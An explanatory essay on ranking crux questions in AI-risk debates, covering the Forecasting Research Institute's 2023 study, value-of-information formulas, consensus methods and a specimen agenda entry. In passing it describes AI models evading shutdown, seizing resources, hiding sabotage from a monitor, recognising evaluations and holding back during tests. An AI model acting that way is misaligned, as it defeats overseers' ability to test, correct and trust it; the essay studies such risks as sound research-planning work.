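The answer to a precise question can still change nobody's mind, so organisers need a way to rank candidate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for the study it ran in April and May 2023. It estimates how much an answer would change each person's view and whether it would bring two opponents closer together. Participants applied it to 37 questions and expected even the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

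### Eight weeks of argument

The study followed a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers blamed the format for this. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

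The institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single subject. It published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in March 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. The team recruited 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Most were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, recommended the first of the concerned participants.

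The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics began by reading the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

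Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. In each two-week round, the staff turned about 11 promising ones into forecasting questions, and everyone spent roughly ten minutes on each. They considered four questions more carefully, for about an hour each. There were 37 questions in total, though a few were versions of the same question, and all but one would have an answer by 2030. Opponents looked for the questions together, unlike in the institute's conditional trees project, where the questions came from separate interviews.

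By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The gap had shrunk by about five percentage points, though the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Little of this change was due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

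### How far an answer would move one person

For value of information (VOI), the improvement a person expects in their own forecast, the institute uses this formula:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new forecast *p* is from an old forecast *q*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

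Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. KL divergence is then how much the new forecast would outscore the old one, on average, if the new one is right. It is zero when the forecast doesn't change. VOI averages the divergence over the two possible answers, weighting each by how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The crux is whether AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030, which this person thinks is 35% likely. A yes would raise their forecast to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms:

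- If yes: 0.28 × log(0.28 ÷ 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 ÷ 0.80) = 0.00797
- If no: 0.157 × log(0.157 ÷ 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 ÷ 0.80) = 0.00266
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

That number means little by itself, so the institute compares it with the highest possible score. A question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217 for someone who puts its probability at 20%. The crux scores 2.08% of that maximum, which is about as good as the best questions were for the median concerned participant.

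The share of the maximum is also a fairer way to compare people who start from very different forecasts. The institute chose a logarithmic measure partly because it considers a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Yet the raw KL divergence is smaller for the first move (about 0.0002) than for the second (about 0.0015). Because someone at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove, the first move is a larger share of the maximum, at about 4.9% compared with 0.8% for the second.

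A simpler measure would be the likelihood ratio, which compares an event's probability if the catastrophe is coming with its probability if not. Dai and colleagues note that the institute rejected such measures because they don't account for how likely the event is to happen. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. A yes would have raised the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic put the chance of a yes at about one in 400, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting for the answer. The institute calls such events red flags. They are useful for planning an emergency response, but researchers who built a programme around them would probably find nothing.

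### Whether it would bring two people closer

VOI concerns one person at a time. Value of discrimination (VOD) is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D(now) − [P(C) × D(if yes) + P(not C) × D(if no)]

D is the disagreement between their two forecasts, *a* and *b*. It is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

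D = KL(*a* ‖ *b*) + KL(*b* ‖ *a*)

A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative. The two people usually disagree about P(C) too, but the formula needs a single value. To get one, the institute converts each person's probability into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the two odds (the square root of their product), and converts the result back into a probability.

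In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice and Bob disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI but agree that explosive economic growth caused by AI by 2030 would make it very likely.

| | P(C) | P(U) now | P(U \| C) | P(U \| not C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Bob | 44% | 40% | 90% | 0.7% |

Alice and Bob's case is an extreme version of Ada and Ben's. Their disagreement is now 0.71, and it would drop to zero if the growth happens and to about 0.005 if it doesn't. Alice's odds on the growth are about 0.010 and Bob's are about 0.786, which gives a pooled probability of 8.2%. Their expected disagreement after learning the answer is therefore 0.918 × 0.005, or about 0.005. VOD is the difference, 0.705, or 99.3% of their current disagreement.

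Nobody in the study found a question nearly that good. The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The institute calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. This question, in one of its two versions, was the most convergent for 49 pairs. The next best was the most convergent for seven.

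The median pair on this question had the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | P(C) | P(U) now | P(U \| C) | P(U \| not C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

This pair starts 22.7 points apart. A yes would leave them about 30 points apart, and a no about 19. The pooled probability of a yes is 22.2%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Reducing the gap in points by that percentage gives about 21.5, while the probability-weighted average of the two possible gaps is 21.7. Either way, the best question in the study would bring this pair about one point closer.

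Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the answer, so nearly all of any narrowing would come from Yael. Only Blake expects the gap to shrink. By Blake's estimate of P(C), it should fall to 20.9 points, because METR will probably find nothing and Yael will become less worried. By Yael's estimate, it should stay at 22.7, because nobody can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction on average. The expected convergence comes from counting Blake's estimate of P(C) as well as Yael's.

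When one person hardly moves, the change in the gap is roughly:

change in gap ≈ [pooled P(C) − mover's P(C)] × [mover's P(U | C) − mover's P(U | not C)]

For Blake and Yael this is (22.2% − 31.5%) × 11.1 points, or about −1 point. So a question tends to bring such a pair together when the sceptic is more confident than the worried person that the answer will be reassuring. In another pair, Flint, the sceptic, gave METR's finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. The same question would remove 23% of their disagreement, mainly because an answer of no would lower Riley's forecast from 30% to about 24%.

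The pattern reverses for the most divergent question, which was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, Riley's own estimate would drop from 30% to 15%, and if not, it would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move and gave the event only a 1% chance. Claire therefore expected the answer that would raise Riley's estimate, which should widen the gap from 30 points to about 33.

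### What scored well and what scored nothing

The table shows nine of the 37 questions. The VOI and VOD figures are medians, expressed as shares of the maximum, and figures in the same row may come from different people. Every question has a 2030 deadline except the last, which has a 2070 deadline.

| Question | P(C), concerned | P(C), sceptics | VOI, concerned | VOI, sceptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
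| METR finds that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | +5.35% |
| The computing needed for top results in a field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% | +1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | +0.57% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | +0.09% |
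| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without a bug | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0.00% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% | −1.64% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in a year | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

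The results for the coding and mathematics questions are the most surprising, given how much of the public argument is about what AI can do. Learning the answer to either would not change the median sceptic's view of the risk at all. The sceptics did not expect less of AI than the concerned group did, since their median forecast was slightly higher on coding and twice as high on mathematics. AI progress has since made some of these questions out of date, but the sceptics had said in advance that such progress would not worry them.

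Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. They included whether the US government would require testing before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Some of them probably scored zero because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would seek power or self-preservation whatever their goals, but one question on this required only four peer-reviewed examples, and a participant pointed out that these would not be hard to produce. The METR question addresses a similar issue with a much harder test, and it scored far higher.

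The two groups' best questions hardly overlapped. Four of the concerned group's top five were about alignment, such as whether researchers would find a solution or whether models would turn out to be misaligned. The sceptics' were about whether anyone was likely to develop a technology capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI had seized resources or swung an election. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median risk estimate to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged, so research that reassured one group could fail to move the other.

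Each group's highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If forecasters they respected became worried, participants would probably assume that something had happened to justify it, rather than simply follow them. These questions show whom each side listens to, but they are no use on a research agenda, because researchers can't investigate them without first finding the evidence that would change those people's minds.

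The question about explosive economic growth shows that a large disagreement about the answer isn't enough to make a question useful for narrowing disagreement about risk. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the two ranges didn't overlap. But unlike Alice and Bob in the invented example, the participants could not agree on what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some argued that it would show AI had become extremely powerful. Others argued that an economy could only grow like that if people had learned to control AI, or at least had survived the year.

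### Why a sceptic can't expect to move far

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If *q* is the chance of later being at 1% or higher, those cases alone contribute at least *q* × 1% to the average. The other cases can't contribute less than zero, so:

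*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, and therefore *q* ≤ 10%

By the same reasoning, a forecast has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), Carlsmith uses these limits to test whether people take their own low estimates seriously. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%, however impressive future AI systems turn out to be.

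The rule limits the size of the expected change, but people can still predict its direction. If a danger depends on something that will probably happen, a forecaster can expect to become slightly more worried when it does. The sceptics were in this position, with a median forecast of 90% that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Suppose someone believes that, puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.1%, and thinks it impossible without such AI. Learning that the AI will definitely arrive would raise their estimate to 0.1% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11%. The sceptics had already allowed for powerful AI, which helps to explain why the coding and mathematics questions scored nothing.

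The limit also means that it is more useful for organisers to judge a list by how much the sceptics would change their forecasts if the unlikely answer came than by whether they expect it to change their minds, since they think it almost certainly won't. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave them far below the concerned group.

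Real people are less consistent than this. Carlsmith describes people who became much more worried when they tried a new model, even though they could have predicted that models would improve, and he had noticed the same pattern in himself. Danger can seem abstract until it is close, so some sceptics may change their views more than their conditional forecasts imply.

### Why did they move so little?

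The study was partly designed to test whether poor mutual understanding explains the disagreement, and the evidence went against that explanation. In a final survey, the institute asked participants for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics could explain that alignment is technically hard and that competition makes companies careless. The concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is difficult and that the case for alarm rests mostly on theory. Field's suggestion that sceptics don't know the safety literature doesn't fit these sceptics, who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and ended at 0.12%.

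The test had gaps, though. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's own first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The institute didn't ask participants directly whether their opponents had understood them, and a few complained that their opponents hadn't. Only the sceptics had assigned reading and sessions with outside specialists, so the study is better evidence that sceptics can hear the case for concern and remain unconvinced than that concerned people can hear the sceptics' case and remain concerned.

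The short horizon also helps explain why the questions didn't narrow the disagreement more. They would be answered by 2030, seven years after the study, while the ultimate question would stay open for another 70 years. If the danger comes from systems that won't exist until the 2050s, an answer in 2030 can't reveal much about it. The institute also suggests that two people who strongly disagree are unlikely to have a single question that would settle the matter, because if they did, they would already disagree less. That may usually be true, but the example of Alice and Bob shows that it doesn't have to be, so the participants may have missed a better question.

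Different expectations about the long run account for a good deal as well. One participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe drop in how people rate their own lives. Here the two groups came surprisingly close:

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
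|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that period | 60% | 70% |

The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays before wide adoption. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

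Part of the disagreement is about speed, which is encouraging because researchers can measure how fast robots improve and how quickly companies adopt AI. But the two groups also disagree about the danger itself. The median forecast of the chance that an AI deliberately wipes out humanity by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. The wider set of outcomes includes some much milder than extinction, and the sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that badly damage well-being. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also close to speculation.

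The remaining explanation is that the groups trust different kinds of argument. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but not on which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill every member of a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought the same of the claim that humanity would carry on safely beside something more intelligent, since the arrival of humans had killed off so many large animals.

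A participant with the pseudonym Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while people who are concerned list everything that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival. Ng's three-step chain uses the first method. Neither method is wrong in itself, but each assumes a default outcome, and the calculation can't show which default is correct.

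The scores fit this account, since the sceptics ignored a theoretical solution to alignment but responded to a demonstration of dangerous abilities. But the institute inferred the difference from what people wrote about AI and didn't measure anyone's general attitude to theory, a weakness that commenters on its summary noticed. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while anyone who expects continuity can point to the record. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that it counts against these arguments that people with good forecasting records weren't persuaded by them.

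The result may be less strange than all of these accounts make it look. The participants talked, read and made forecasts, but they ran no experiments. Apart from the news, they had little new evidence that could have changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had jointly tested their differences, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Hinton and Ng proposed that researchers work on the questions, but the 2023 study didn't include such research. Its result suggests that discussion alone may not bring experts closer, but it is weaker evidence about whether research would.

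### How far to trust the scores

All these scores depend on conditional forecasts, some of which were unstable. The forecasts for the question about two escalating disasters were the least stable. A yes would have raised the concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe to 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question, but lowered it to 17% when they spent an hour. In the hour-long version, one concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe after a yes at 90% and another put it at 6%.

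The institute asked only for P(U | C) and worked out the other half from the law of total probability:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] ÷ P(not C)

This saves time but magnifies small errors when P(C) is high. Suppose someone gives U a 25% chance and C an 80% chance. If they say 30% for P(U | C), the formula gives 5% for P(U | not C). If they say 31%, it gives 1%, and if they say 32%, it gives a negative probability. The institute discarded 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total, but the remaining forecasts could still be badly wrong.

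People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because of the attention policymakers were giving AI. The changes they did predict are hard to interpret. Someone who says a new law would make them more worried may think the law is harmful, or may think governments would pass it only after something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have meant the second, so we can't tell from their answers which policies they thought would reduce the risk.

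Two people can also give different conditional forecasts because they imagine different events. If they are asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that barely meets the resolution criteria. They might react identically to the same event, but the scores would show a disagreement.

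Nobody asked the participants how they would respond to several answers together. The answers are probably correlated, since AI is more likely to write and release improved versions of itself in a world where METR finds power-seeking models. Adding up the scores would then count some evidence twice. But several surprises at once might change a sceptic's view more than the separate scores imply.

Each side had only 11 people, so chance could explain most of the rankings. The institute also picked people for their firm and opposite views, and experts with middling estimates might find more questions that would change their estimates. Opinions varied widely even within each group, so the same METR question removed 5% of the disagreement for one pair and 23% for another.

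Some critics would replace single probabilities with ranges. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main problem in AI risk is ignorance rather than randomness. It describes a die with a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and reporting both numbers is more honest than picking one. If Blake and Yael gave ranges instead of 0.2% and 22.9%, the ranges might overlap. Organisers would then look for research that narrows them, though VOI and VOD would need adapting.

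### Picking a short list

The scores are still useful for sorting questions, provided organisers don't rely on small differences between them. Organisers can easily fix some of the study's problems by asking for both conditional forecasts, allowing an hour for each serious candidate question, and repeating a few questions a week later to see whether the answers change. They should also calculate VOD for each pair of opponents before taking a median, because a question that wouldn't narrow disagreement for most pairs may narrow it considerably for a few.

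Language models can suggest candidate questions but can't yet judge them reliably. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose cruxes for 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and measured how far the market moved when each crux was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved on this.

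Their results also show how much wording matters. One market asked whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. For AI risk, organisers should ask about the first result that would give people new information, rather than the official confirmation that follows.

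Another drawback of the METR question for a research agenda is that its answer may not come until 2030. Evaluators can run the same kind of test now, but a reassuring result today is weaker evidence than one after several more years of progress. The question from LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute, whether safeguards built for one generation of models still work on the next, may be a better choice because each new model brings another result. LeCun expects good results, and a run of them might reassure people who expect the safeguards to fail. The METR question was convergent for the same reason, but here the worried side would have to say beforehand how many good results would reassure it.

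## Writing an agenda that opposing experts will sign

Experts can agree on what to study without agreeing on what is true. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy could both sign a statement that researchers should test whether AI systems can catch each other misbehaving. LeCun would sign because he expects the tests to go well, and Yampolskiy because he expects them to go badly, so signing would not bring their views any closer.

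Most published agendas on AI safety are lists of priorities. They name topics that deserve money and attention, and their signatories agree only that the topics are worthwhile. Hinton and Ng wanted their list to bring experts closer together, which a list of priorities can't do by itself. A list of contested questions also records which answer each signatory expects and what they would conclude if they were wrong, so signing it means accepting a fair test of one's own view.

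### How large groups choose questions

Conservation biologists have a well-tried procedure for picking the 100 most important questions in a field. The British ecologist William Sutherland has led a series of these exercises, each involving a large group. For the one on global biodiversity, published in 2009, representatives of conservation organisations and a dozen academics collected 2,291 questions from 761 people. This group voted by email to make a shortlist, then met for two days to cut it to 100. At workshops of this kind, small groups usually take one theme each, merge the questions that overlap, reword the rest and vote on them.

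Sutherland's group also had rules about wording. A question needed a factual answer that didn't depend on anyone's values, a research team had to be able to answer it with a realistic study, and "it all depends" could not be the answer. Organisers of an AI agenda could adopt those rules unchanged. But the group also discouraged most yes-or-no questions, which a list of contested questions needs so that experts can attach a probability to each answer.

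A pooled vote can remove the questions that matter most to the smaller side. Suppose 30 worried experts and 10 sceptics vote, and a question needs half the votes to survive. A question that every sceptic considers decisive and nobody else cares about gets 25% and is dropped. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the two sides' best questions hardly overlapped, so if one side had been much larger, a pooled vote would mostly have produced that side's list. Organisers can avoid this by having each side vote separately and giving both the same number of places on the agenda.

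The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, without knowing who the others are.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them.
3. The experts answer again, and those whose answers are far from the middle explain why.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing.

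In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The highest first estimate was a hundred times the lowest. After five rounds, the highest was only about twice the lowest, though nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate.

Anonymity helps dissenters, who don't have to contradict a Turing Award winner in public. But the repeated summaries push people toward the middle, and those who are tired of explaining themselves may give in or drop out, which looks like agreement in the final figures. Organisers should therefore publish the spread of answers, the outliers' reasons and the number of people who left. They can also use the method to find disagreement, by building a list of contested questions from those on which answers stay far apart after several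 rounds.

Even a single round of ratings can point to such questions if organisers look at the spread as well as the average. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, includes the variance of the ratings, which measures how far they are from their average. Specialists largely agreed on the importance of evaluation methods (a variance of 0.44) and of overseeing AI agents (0.50). They were split over building AI systems with verifiable designs (2.63) and over tracing the circuits inside a network (2.95). Between seven and 14 people rated each of these, so the figures are rough. Still, organisers looking for contested questions would start with the last two and ask the raters what they disagree about.

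### What the Singapore participants agreed on

The most international attempt at a shared agenda began on 26 April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several governments' AI safety institutes. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, drafted the text from earlier agendas and the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence. Participants then commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The published account mentions no vote. SCAI's conference web page of the same title describes the need for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable".

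The 2025 text had three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026, with 13 countries represented, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes reporting incidents, tracing AI-generated content and preparing for AI-assisted attacks. It had been a subsection of control, but Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

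Getting competing companies and countries to endorse one text is an achievement, and it helps governments decide what to fund. The text also identifies areas where rivals lose little by cooperating. For example, developers could share filters that keep bioweapon instructions out of training data, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

Bengio and colleagues found a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but acknowledged that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research objectives. Both statements can be true if the contributors agreed on what belongs in the document but disagreed about what should come first.

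Most of the entries name something to build or improve, such as tests that are harder to game or safeguards that resist tampering. Few people would object to these, and no result would count against anyone's view. The entry on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network produces its outputs) is closer to a contested question. Its main goal is to find out whether the new techniques are any better than simpler methods, which it describes as unclear. Specialists in the 2025 survey were split over closely related work, so experts probably disagree about this question too. But the entry doesn't include who expects which answer, how much better the new techniques would have to be, or by when. Another entry is about how plausible and how imminent an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is. That is close to the centre of the dispute between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", but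 the entry gives no rival answers.

The 2025 edition was more open about disagreement in one place. In its section on loss of control, Song and colleagues noted that experts disagreed on how likely it was, with opinions ranging from implausible to likely, and called for better methods to produce "more evidence and consensus". The 2026 version of the section omits this passage. The editors may have needed the space, since the new section describes many recent experiments, but someone who read only that section would not learn how widely experts disagree about the danger.

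### How far experts agree on particular projects

People who endorse the same heading may still disagree about the projects under it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures this disagreement. The study was designed to test whether AI models can judge safety research, so it first had to measure how well researchers agree with each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 project proposals in response to 45 research problems. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair. Random choices would match about 50% of the time.

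| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test | 77% |

Discussion made researchers agree more with colleagues outside the conversation only when they were confident, and just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence. Baig and colleagues got the 77% from pairs they had selected because a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They were looking for cases where people agree, according to Anthropic's blog post on the study. Organisers of an agenda also have to make hard choices, so the 53% is more relevant to them.

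That figure may understate how much researchers would agree on a real agenda. The proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, so many were probably of similar quality. A commenter on the online summary of *TASTE* also calculated that raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Scientists in other fields don't agree much more. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), reviewers who judged research ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability agreed about 61% of the time.

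On the other hand, all ten researchers came from two organisations devoted to AI safety, and a group that included sceptics would probably agree even less. The seed proposals covered topics such as scalable oversight (using people or weaker systems to supervise stronger ones), which the Singapore participants also endorsed. So experts can largely agree that a topic matters while agreeing little more than they would by chance on which projects would advance it.

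The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed:

- In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, its relation to the original problem was ambiguous, or someone didn't know about earlier work.
- In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations.
- In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.
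- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Clearer writing and a short conversation can remove much of the first group. Organisers can use the second group to build a list of contested questions, because an experiment might settle each of those disagreements. They could record these disagreements whenever experts rate proposals, instead of reporting only the average rating. They can't yet leave the rating to a language model, since the best one in the study matched the researchers' choices only 60% of the time.

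### A specimen entry

One question in LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute is whether safeguards built for one generation of AI models still work on the next. The entry below puts that question in a form that both sides could sign. The safeguard in the entry is a monitor, a separate AI system that reads another model's work and flags anything suspicious. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the entry | Text |
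|---|---|
| **Question** | Will a monitor built for the AI models of January 2027 still catch sabotage by the models of mid-2028, after a month of repairs? |
| **Test** | Researchers instruct each model to hide a security flaw in each of 500 programming tasks. They set the monitor so that it wrongly flags 1% of honest work. The miss rate is the share of working flaws it fails to flag, and for the 2027 models it is 10%. |
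| **Resolution criteria** | *Yes* if the average miss rate is 20% or less for the most capable model that each of three named developers has released by 30 June 2028. *No* if it is higher. The test is void if any model produces fewer than 300 working flaws. |
| **Rival answers** | The sceptic gives *yes* a 90% chance. The worried expert gives it 40%. |
| **If the answer is *yes*** | The worried expert's forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 falls from 20% to 14%. The sceptic's falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. |
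| **If the answer is *no*** | The worried expert's forecast rises to 24%. The sceptic's rises to 1.4%. |
| **Owner** | A named researcher at a public testing institute, with one deputy chosen by each side |
| **Deadline** | 31 December 2028 |
| **If there is no answer by then** | A person must approve every change that the three developers' AI systems make to security software, until the question is resolved. |

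The test allows a month of repairs because LeCun expects people to fix safeguards as they go. If it banned repairs, it would not test his view, and he could reasonably ignore a bad result. The test also requires at least 300 working flaws because some models can now recognise when researchers are testing them. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which the testing group Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations of a Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model could recognise tests. A model that held back during the sabotage test might produce few working flaws and make the monitor look better than it is.

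The threshold also has to be too large for chance alone to produce. With 500 flaws per model, the measured miss rates of two models with a true rate of 10% would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points, so a rise from 10% to more than 20% would be a real change.

The forecasts are consistent with the law of total probability. The two experts start 19.5 points apart, and a *yes* would narrow the gap to 13.6 points, while a *no* would widen it to 22.6. Pooling their probabilities with the Forecasting Research Institute's method gives *yes* a 71% chance, so the expected gap is 0.71 × 13.6 plus 0.29 × 22.6, or about 16.2 points, which is 3.3 points narrower than at the start. The best question in the 2023 study would have brought the median pair only about one point closer, so real signatories' forecasts would probably imply a smaller narrowing than this.

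The rows on what each side would conclude are the hardest to fill in. If nobody on one side will name a result that would change their forecast, the question is not a crux for them and belongs on a list of priorities instead. Signatories should complete these rows before anyone runs the test, and both sides should have to agree to any later changes.

### Wording that everyone can sign

People drafting a joint text tend to make it vaguer until the objections stop. In Sutherland's first exercise, on British ecology in 2006, representatives of policy organisations reduced 1,003 questions to 100, and they clearly preferred general questions to narrow ones. Policymakers deal with broad issues, but researchers usually answer specific questions, so someone still had to work out the specific question behind each general one.

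Before anyone signs, organisers can test the wording by inventing several results, including borderline ones, and asking people from both sides to decide separately whether each counts as a yes or a no. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. For the specimen entry, organisers might ask how to count the result if a developer releases no new model in time, or if a model hides a flaw so badly that the program crashes. Organisers can also ask each signatory privately how likely a yes is. If they all give nearly the same figure, the question doesn't belong on a list of contested questions.

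Some people who would have signed a vague version will refuse a precise one. The precise version is usually still better, because ten signatures from each side on a real test would narrow the disagreement more than a hundred on a statement that monitoring matters. But precision isn't enough, as the 2023 study's question about four peer-reviewed examples of power-seeking showed.

### Missing sceptics

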